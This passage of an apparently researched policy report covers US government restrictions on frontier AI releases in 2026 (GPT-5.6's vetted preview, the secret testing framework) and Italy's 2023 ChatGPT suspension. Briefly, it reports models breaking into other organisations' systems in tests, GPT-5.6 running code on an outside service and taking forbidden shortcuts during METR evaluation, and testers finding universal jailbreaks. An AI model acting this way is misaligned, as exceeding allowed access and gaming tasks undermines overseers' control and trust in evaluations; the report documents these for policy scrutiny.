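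Lutnick said "They've done what we asked" a month after the July disclosure, which suggests that he did not regard the incidents as a breach of the June agreement. He may have considered them outside its scope, or judged that Anthropic had handled them well.

### Anthropic's draft law

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would replace this kind of discretion with a legal test. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which cites Politico, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge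 in Washington to suspend the model.

The bill explicitly covers a model's own actions, which the June commitments do not. However, the damage disclosed in July was far below the bill's threshold, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that much worse damage was imminent. It would have faced the same difficulty with Amazon's jailbreak in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because it lost its two best models for 18 days when no such threshold applied.

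## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

Officials got OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models in June just by asking, whereas Anthropic's draft law would make them persuade a judge before they could stop a model. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. The public got them on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

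### How the request came about

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the cheapest. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month by 26 June, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic.

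PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not at first planned to limit access. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve customers individually.

Two White House offices, neither of which runs export controls, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its framework for testing new models. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President.

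A source told Axios that Lutnick then spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, describes a blunter call, in which Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead with its planned limited release without agreement from more agencies, although the company had already told senior officials about the plan.

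### Whether the model was "Mythos-like"

The Axios source attributed the government's intervention to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, not to a stricter approach to AI companies. The published tests partly support this.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks | OpenAI | 73.5% | Mythos Preview 74.2% |
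| "The Last Ones": taking over a simulated company network | UK AI Security Institute | 7 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5, 2 of 10; Mythos Preview, 3 of 10, and 6 of 10 in a newer version |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products | Irregular, a security firm | 19 of 197 challenges | GPT-5.5, 11 of 205 |

On the simulated network, Sol did at least as well as Mythos Preview, although the institute may have run the two models under different limits. Irregular, however, rated Sol as only equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had been selling to the public since April. The blog post *GPT-5.6* by thezvi interprets OpenAI's technical report as showing a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 that still fell short of Mythos.

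OpenAI placed Sol below the "Critical" level of its own risk framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

The case for holding back the cheaper models is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Luna scored below GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, in the company's internal hacking challenges, yet the public could not use Luna for 13 days. Officials could have argued that a cheap model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, but no published account gives their reason for restricting Luna.

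### Approval "customer by customer"

Altman told staff about the limited preview on 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described the procedure as one in which it shares names and the government gives feedback.

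These descriptions could all describe the same procedure, in which OpenAI proposed a customer, officials looked at the name, and OpenAI opened the account if the officials were satisfied. They differ on whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer if officials objected. Altman's word "approving" implies that it could not, and he was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to carry it out.

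No public account of the selection says which office answered for the government, what criteria it used, how long it took or whether it turned anyone down. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. Partners used the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that they could also use the models through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

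OpenAI expected to add more companies in the week after 26 June, but apparently never published a later count. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI announced the public launch on 7 July and wrote that it was "expanding preview access globally now". Officials had probably stopped checking individual names by then, since anyone could sign up two days later.

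The request gave officials control over more customers than export law had in Anthropic's case. The June controls did not cover Americans using a model inside the United States, whereas OpenAI needed approval for every customer, including American ones. Legion LegalTech could challenge a government order, but a customer rejected for the GPT-5.6 preview would have struggled to sue because the decision was formally OpenAI's.

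### What testers did and what OpenAI changed

CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When CAISI announced an expanded testing programme in May, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been the first companies to let it examine their systems. CAISI has not published what it tested in GPT-5.6 or what it found.

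In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for the preview period, and in the 9 July version it judged them sufficient for general availability. Four private firms had been looking for universal jailbreaks since 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch. More than half of their work came before the preview began, so not all of it was due to the government's request.

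The most worrying results came from the UK AI Security Institute, which found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its abilities. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific techniques, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The finding is less alarming because the institute's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers cannot see. FAR.AI's later test, which used only published techniques, found no universal jailbreak.

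Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Fable 5. The government ordered Fable 5 suspended over a bypass that Anthropic considers minor, when the same institute had only made progress towards a universal jailbreak. GPT-5.6 went on general release although the institute expected further universal jailbreaks to appear. Perhaps American officials had not seen the British results, or perhaps they cared more about how quickly a developer responded than about how many vulnerabilities testers found, but neither explanation is documented.

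Comparing the two system cards shows some changes over the 13 days:

- Users whose requests the safeguards block can now easily retry them on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex.
- Individuals in Trusted Access for Cyber must turn on stronger account security to keep the most cyber-capable models.
- OpenAI says it is taking further steps to keep high-risk organisations and countries out of that programme.

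The July card also states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI compared Sol with older models, not with the preview version, so the figure does not show what changed during the two weeks. On OpenAI's own set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 81.6% of dangerous cybersecurity content in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. That is practically no change, although this test is little guide to resistance to new jailbreaks. The June card already reports a fix that cut the success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack from 10% to zero.

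OpenAI also wanted the partners to show whether legitimate users could still finish their tasks when safeguards paused or refused a request. About 20 companies can report false alarms, but they cannot show how well the safeguards will work when millions of strangers, some of them hostile, use the model.

Testers also saw problems that limiting who could use the model would not solve. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the UK institute. METR, the independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete alone. The model took forbidden shortcuts so often that METR's estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the shortcuts.

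### The two positions

OpenAI accepted the preview but objected to it in the same announcement. The company called the preview a "short-term step" and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to help the administration design "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman told staff in a memo that he had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model", according to The Decoder.

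He correctly forecast a general release a "couple of weeks later". This supports OpenAI's claim that cooperation was a quick route to release, but it does not show that refusing would have been slower.

The administration argued that it needed time. Trump had ordered a testing framework on 2 June, agencies had until August to complete it, and a model of roughly Mythos's strength was ready to launch before that deadline. The Axios source said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards, and added that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". An official had similarly said after the Anthropic order that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. Treating OpenAI in a similar way also weakened the suspicion that the administration was only punishing Anthropic.

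The two sides described the end of the preview differently. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad rollout of GPT-5.6. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). A White House official then denied any approval, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

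The official was right about the law, since Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo and with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to approve the model. If the decisions had been entirely OpenAI's, it would have had no reason to send officials its customers' names.

### Delay before launch and recall after it

| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
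|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Request | Export controls |
| Length | 13 days of preview | 18 days of suspension |
| Users who lost a working product | None | Hundreds of millions, on Anthropic's figure for its deployment |
| Notice to the developer | Weeks of talks, though the exact terms came late | About 90 minutes |
| Access in the meantime | About 20 companies at first | None to Fable 5; about 100 organisations to Mythos 5 from 26 June |

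Delaying a release is less disruptive than recalling a model. Nobody had built GPT-5.6 into a hospital's software or a bank's security checks, so nothing broke, and OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5. Testers could also look for weaknesses before criminals had the model. After a recall, officials have to assume that someone may already have used the flaw.

The harm from a delay is easy to overlook because it falls on people who never had the product. A software maintainer outside the preview could not use Sol to look for flaws in June. OpenAI warned that models may help defenders more than attackers for only a short time. The 13-day delay probably mattered little to most people outside the preview, but a review that lasted several months could leave them exposed while developers elsewhere caught up.

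OpenAI also lost time in the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* pointed out that each week of the preview gave rivals a chance to court the business customers OpenAI wanted. Anthropic, its main rival, could not do so for the first few days because Fable 5 was still offline. From 1 July, Anthropic was selling its best public model again while GPT-5.6 was still in limited preview.

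A recall also attracts more opposition than a delayed launch. The suspension of Fable 5 brought a lawsuit, an open letter from security professionals and questions from Congress within two weeks, because customers could see what they had lost. A delay leaves fewer people with a grievance they can prove. Both officials who want to avoid harm and those who want to avoid scrutiny will therefore prefer to act before a launch.

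### How free OpenAI was to refuse

OpenAI could formally have refused the government's request. Cybersecurity Dive stressed that the request was not a binding order, and OpenAI did not answer the publication's question about why it complied. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. There is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI with export controls.

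Commentators infer from the circumstances that the government pressured OpenAI, and the circumstances do support this. The Decoder wrote that the case shows "just how voluntary that review really is", and The Next Web wrote that a government able to restrict a launch can also stop one. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days before he called Altman, and he could have sent OpenAI a similar letter the same afternoon. Anthropic had declined to withdraw its models when officials first asked, and its best model was still offline. Any company's board would have noticed this, and the head of BIS suggested as much to Congress in July.

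OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree. It was already cooperating before the Anthropic order, and it wanted a say in the framework. In its announcement, it wrote that it had paired the model with stronger safeguards and a phased release because of uncertainty about the tests and the model's "broader step change in capabilities." This suggests that OpenAI agreed with the government at least in part, though it may have been trying to make an unavoidable decision look better.

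OpenAI would probably have staggered the launch in some form without the June order, but it would have been much less likely to let officials approve its customers one at a time. The company had not expected that condition and objected to it publicly. It accepted the condition while the official who had shut down its rival's models was asking for more agencies to sign off.

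## The executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished testing framework

When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, they had not finished the testing framework meant for such cases. They completed it by the August deadline but kept the text secret, so Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June is still the main public guide to how the scheme works.

### How a model enters the scheme

In section 3 of the White House order, Trump told officials to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not count as a covered frontier model.

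| Step | Who acts | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting others | Nothing, because the process is classified |
| Decide when a model counts as covered | The NSA's director, consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA | Nothing |
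| Ask whether a particular model is covered | The developer, if it wishes | Only what the developer or officials disclose |
| Give the government early access | The developer, if it wishes | Only what the developer or officials disclose |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and officials together | Only what the developer or officials disclose |

A developer training a model that it expects to be much better at finding software flaws may ask officials during development whether the model will be covered. If it will be, the developer may let them examine it, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks, and then work with them to pick the first outside users. The developer can decline at every step, and the order sets no penalty for declining.

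A developer may not be able to tell on its own whether the scheme applies to it. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes benchmarks "against which industry may assess their models", but officials share results only "as appropriate". The newsletter writer hightechir concludes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer has to approach the government to find out.

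Trump did not make any single agency responsible for examining the models that developers submit. The NSA has the central role in the benchmarks, while CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only consulted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations and that Congress should fix each agency's role by law. The NSA probably knows more than CAISI about real attacks on foreign and American networks. But it is an intelligence agency that wants to use such models, so outsiders may trust its ratings less than CAISI's.

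The order gives trusted partners early access in order to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". In a separate section, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are smaller than the Fortune 500 companies that reportedly filled much of the June list for Mythos 5. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent. If it works, it could relieve the overloaded maintainers who struggled with Glasswing's findings.

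The framework is described as voluntary because, under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it did not stop Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who kept a model longer than 30 days.

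The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in a voluntary framework. Major developers might not take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would also give spies an attractive target.

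### When the 30 days run

News reports disagree about when the government's period of up to 30 days falls. CBS News wrote that companies would share models before releasing them to the public, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, gives the same account. The Miami Herald wrote that the period comes before release to "trusted partners".

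Under section 3(b)(ii), developers may give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Miami Herald describes this clause correctly, and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. The word "other" suggests that Trump treated the government as the first trusted partner.

The order therefore sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model. Officials could test a model for 30 days, and partners could then use it for another month before its public release. GPT-5.6 followed roughly this sequence before the framework existed.

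If a developer planned to skip the partner stage, the usual press account would probably be right in practice, because the public would be the first outside users. The unpublished framework may also have a different rule for counting the days.

The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft of the order called for reviews of up to 90 days, and the White House cut this to 30 after companies objected that a longer review would slow their releases. CBS News reported that Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

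### What is known of the August framework

The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to an official list of records described below. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have to work partly from memory.

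People briefed at the meeting told Axios what it contained:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several offices take part in the review.
- Developers should submit models that are close to public release.

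The definition is vague because the framework apparently does not explain "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". A source described it to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This is less of a problem for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models obviously qualify, than for a smaller developer with one unusually strong model, which may not know whether officials expect to hear from it. The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but a developer would still have to ask about it.

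Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the version customers will use. It also leaves less time to fix problems, and a developer that has announced a launch date will be reluctant to postpone it.

The framework has no procedure for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. Officials presented the framework shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents happened at the stage the framework covers, so the omission is serious, although companies may still report such incidents privately.

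### Open-weight models

Officials left open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, out of the framework. According to Axios, they added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting such models after release. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models later.

Part of this exemption exists because nobody can recall weights that are already in circulation. That also makes testing before publication more valuable, because it is officials' only chance to find a problem in time. An American developer could publish a model as capable as Mythos Preview without being covered by the framework.

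The best argument for the exemption is that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. If officials delayed only American open models, users might switch to Chinese ones. That is a stronger reason to keep reviews short than to have none.

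Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before the meeting. There is no public evidence that he secured the exemption, though people have been suspicious of the timing.

### Why the text is secret

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified, which implies that the framework was unclassified at the time. The order makes the benchmarks secret but not the framework. Other people defended the secrecy to The Daily Signal, citing national security and saying that the text was still changing.

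Some secrecy is easy to justify, because companies or foreign governments that knew the test questions could train models to look weaker or stronger than they are. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that the benchmark might need protection but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Knowing how many days the review lasts or who may appeal would not help a developer cheat on a hacking test.

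Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and that Congress needed to see the text before writing its own rules.

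*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the coalition also thought the secrecy helped the biggest companies. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, though Forlini's sources saw "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting. A company that helped edit the draft has an advantage over one that has never read it, because it can plan its next launch around the rules.

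The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September.

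On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list of what it withheld, which runs to 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal advice |
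| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out even part of a page for release. This fits poorly with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the text later, or the remark may have been careless. A judge could examine the documents privately and decide whether the claim is valid, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling.

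The government cited only the draft order from May as the framework's legal authority. A voluntary programme needs little such authority because companies can agree to hand over their models, but officials would need much more to require a developer to take part.

### Whether anything has replaced it

By early December, no published text had replaced the framework, and Congress had not put it into law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its supporters are rewriting it for the Congress that meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised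 to investigate AI companies. A committee could demand the framework from the administration without waiting for the lawsuit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, adds internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways, a danger that the reported parts of the August framework do not address. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The published commitments do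 not change the government's early access to models.

### GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known model to go through the new review. In August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its risk framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level.

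Altman told Axios that week that OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review, and called the process "productive". He added that such work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. He is so far the main public source on the review. Neither he nor the government has published what officials tested, how long they took or whether they asked for changes.

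OpenAI applies its "Critical" label by its own criteria, while the NSA uses a secret threshold to decide whether a model is "covered" under the government's scheme. Astra is very probably covered, because officials designed the scheme in response to weaker models, but nobody has announced a designation.

OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with selected organisations and planned to open Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This arrangement is similar to Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. OpenAI presented these limits as its own decision, and its risk framework gave it reasons to set them without a government request.

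The short wait is surprising because this model had a higher cyber rating than GPT-5.6, yet it was due to reach paying customers within days of its first partners. GPT-5.6 had been limited to partners for 13 days. Officials may have finished their tests before the launch this time, or they may have been satisfied because the public version blocked the dangerous functions. Either way, the framework does not seem to have created a long queue.

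Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, like its earlier Mythos models, to approved partners. By September no export control required this, so the decision was formally Anthropic's, but it is unclear whether officials influenced its choice of partners. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. It is not publicly known whether the government asked Google to.

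### Whether this is licensing in fact

The order does not create a licensing system, because developers do not need permission to launch a model. They can lawfully launch one that no official has seen. The dispute is about whether any developer would risk doing so.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then got OpenAI to limit a launch, and then adopted secret rules for later releases. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, and the June order against Anthropic acts as a threat to every developer.

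Conner worries mainly about abuse. He imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests this has happened, but secret lists would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did. But Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by courts.

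Other critics had reached similar conclusions before the framework was finished. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the launch and without consistent rules. An ordinary licence has published conditions and a way to appeal.

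Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, is another prominent critic. A passage apparently by Ball in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (thezvi) predicts that courts will settle the issues raised in June. It suggests that constitutional protection for speech should carry a lot of weight because the product is a language model. Some safety advocates fear that a ruling on those grounds would make any regulation of AI impossible. The writer thinks this unlikely and would rather have rules for the companies that build frontier models than for each model.

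Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. The government helps choose who gets a model first, so participation can win a developer important customers. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials could use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A developer that needs a quick answer before a launch might agree to a condition that no law requires.

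Defenders of the scheme can point to section 3(c) and to the White House's claim that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". They can also note that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and that three of them had helped to edit it. The scheme leaves out open-weight models and probably most companies with less advanced systems, so it is far from a general permit requirement for AI. Developers also benefit, because government testers may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do.

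A company's consent is weaker evidence of willingness when the government has recently shut down a competitor's product. It is still some evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with government testers before June and might well have agreed to some form of early review without any threat.

The 28 withheld messages are the best new evidence. Bot Mutiny describes them as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and the day Altman told staff the government was approving customers one by one. His account therefore looks accurate, and the practice apparently continued until at least mid-September.

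This is strong evidence that officials control, or at least heavily influence, who gets some models early. It does not show that developers need permission for a general release, and a White House official has explicitly denied that they do.

| Evidence | Would suggest licensing | Would suggest a voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A developer launches a covered model without a review, or over officials' objections | Commerce sends it an export-control letter | Officials take no action against it |
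| The text of the framework | General release depends on officials' agreement | The developer may launch when the review period ends, whatever officials think |
| The 28 messages | Officials rejected customers, and developers obeyed | Officials only acknowledged the lists or gave advice |
| Other messages between officials and developers | Officials mention export controls when a company hesitates | Companies refuse requests without consequences |

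An open refusal by a developer would be the most reliable test of whether the scheme is voluntary, because it would show what officials do and not only what they wrote. It is also the test least likely to happen soon. A developer with billions of dollars in sales at stake has little reason to risk another letter from Commerce, and if every developer cooperates, outsiders cannot tell a voluntary scheme from a compulsory one. The documents are therefore more likely to settle the question, which makes the lawsuit over them more important than most disputes about government records.

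## Suspensions and legal powers outside the United States

Three years before the Commerce Department's order, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante Privacy), issued an order that cut off access in Italy to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It then published the conditions under which the service could return. The Italian order is a counterexample, at least for users in one country, to the claim in *Fable's Return and Fallout* that no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

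### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The case began with a software fault on 20 March 2023 that exposed some users' personal data and queries. The authority opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports about the fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order, which the board ratified on 8 April.

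The legal basis was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Under Article 58(2)(f), an authority can limit a company's processing of data for a time or ban it altogether. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, summarise four findings:

- OpenAI had not told users and other people how it collected and used their data.
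- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

Three of the four findings concerned people whose data OpenAI had used, many of whom had never opened ChatGPT. The last concerned the risk that ChatGPT would give users answers unsuitable for them.

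The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. Stanzione limited the processing of data about people in Italy but did not tell OpenAI to switch the service off. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

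OpenAI could comply by checking where a connection came from, which is much easier than checking citizenship. The block therefore applied to anyone in Italy, including American tourists, but not to Italians living abroad. OpenAI could keep serving users elsewhere, although anyone in Italy could get around the block by routing their connection through another country. The block also did nothing about data that OpenAI had already used for training, because the same model kept running elsewhere.

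### Nine conditions and a month without service

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company then asked in writing for the restriction to end. On 11 April the Garante answered with nine requirements, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It imposed them under Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR, which lets an authority order a company to bring its processing into line with the law.

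| | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and what rights people had | 30 April |
| 2 | Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April |
| 3 | Give them a tool to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible | 30 April |
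| 4 | Show the privacy notice to new users before they registered and to existing users when they next logged in | 30 April |
| 5 | Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April |
| 6 | Let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest | 30 April |
| 7 | Ask all users in Italy their age and exclude minors | 30 April |
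| 8 | Submit a plan for age verification that would exclude children under 13, and older minors without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, work to start by 30 September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May |

OpenAI had to complete only the first seven before ChatGPT could return. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) explained that meeting them would remove the urgency behind the original order. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Garante acknowledged the company's "steps forward" and continued its investigation alongside a new task force of European data protection authorities.

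Most of the conditions were specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, anyone could see whether OpenAI's website had the notice and the objection forms. Some conditions were modest. The age check in condition 7 relied on the age a user declared, so a child could get in by giving a false one. Condition 3 allowed for the possibility that OpenAI could not correct what its model had learned about a person.

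*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a privacy specialist's commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum, credits the suspension with real changes to the product within weeks and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. It also mentions a harsher outcome for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service that was still banned in Italy in March 2026 because it had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. The Garante's method therefore seems to work best on a company that wants to return and is willing to negotiate.

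### The fine and the Rome judgment

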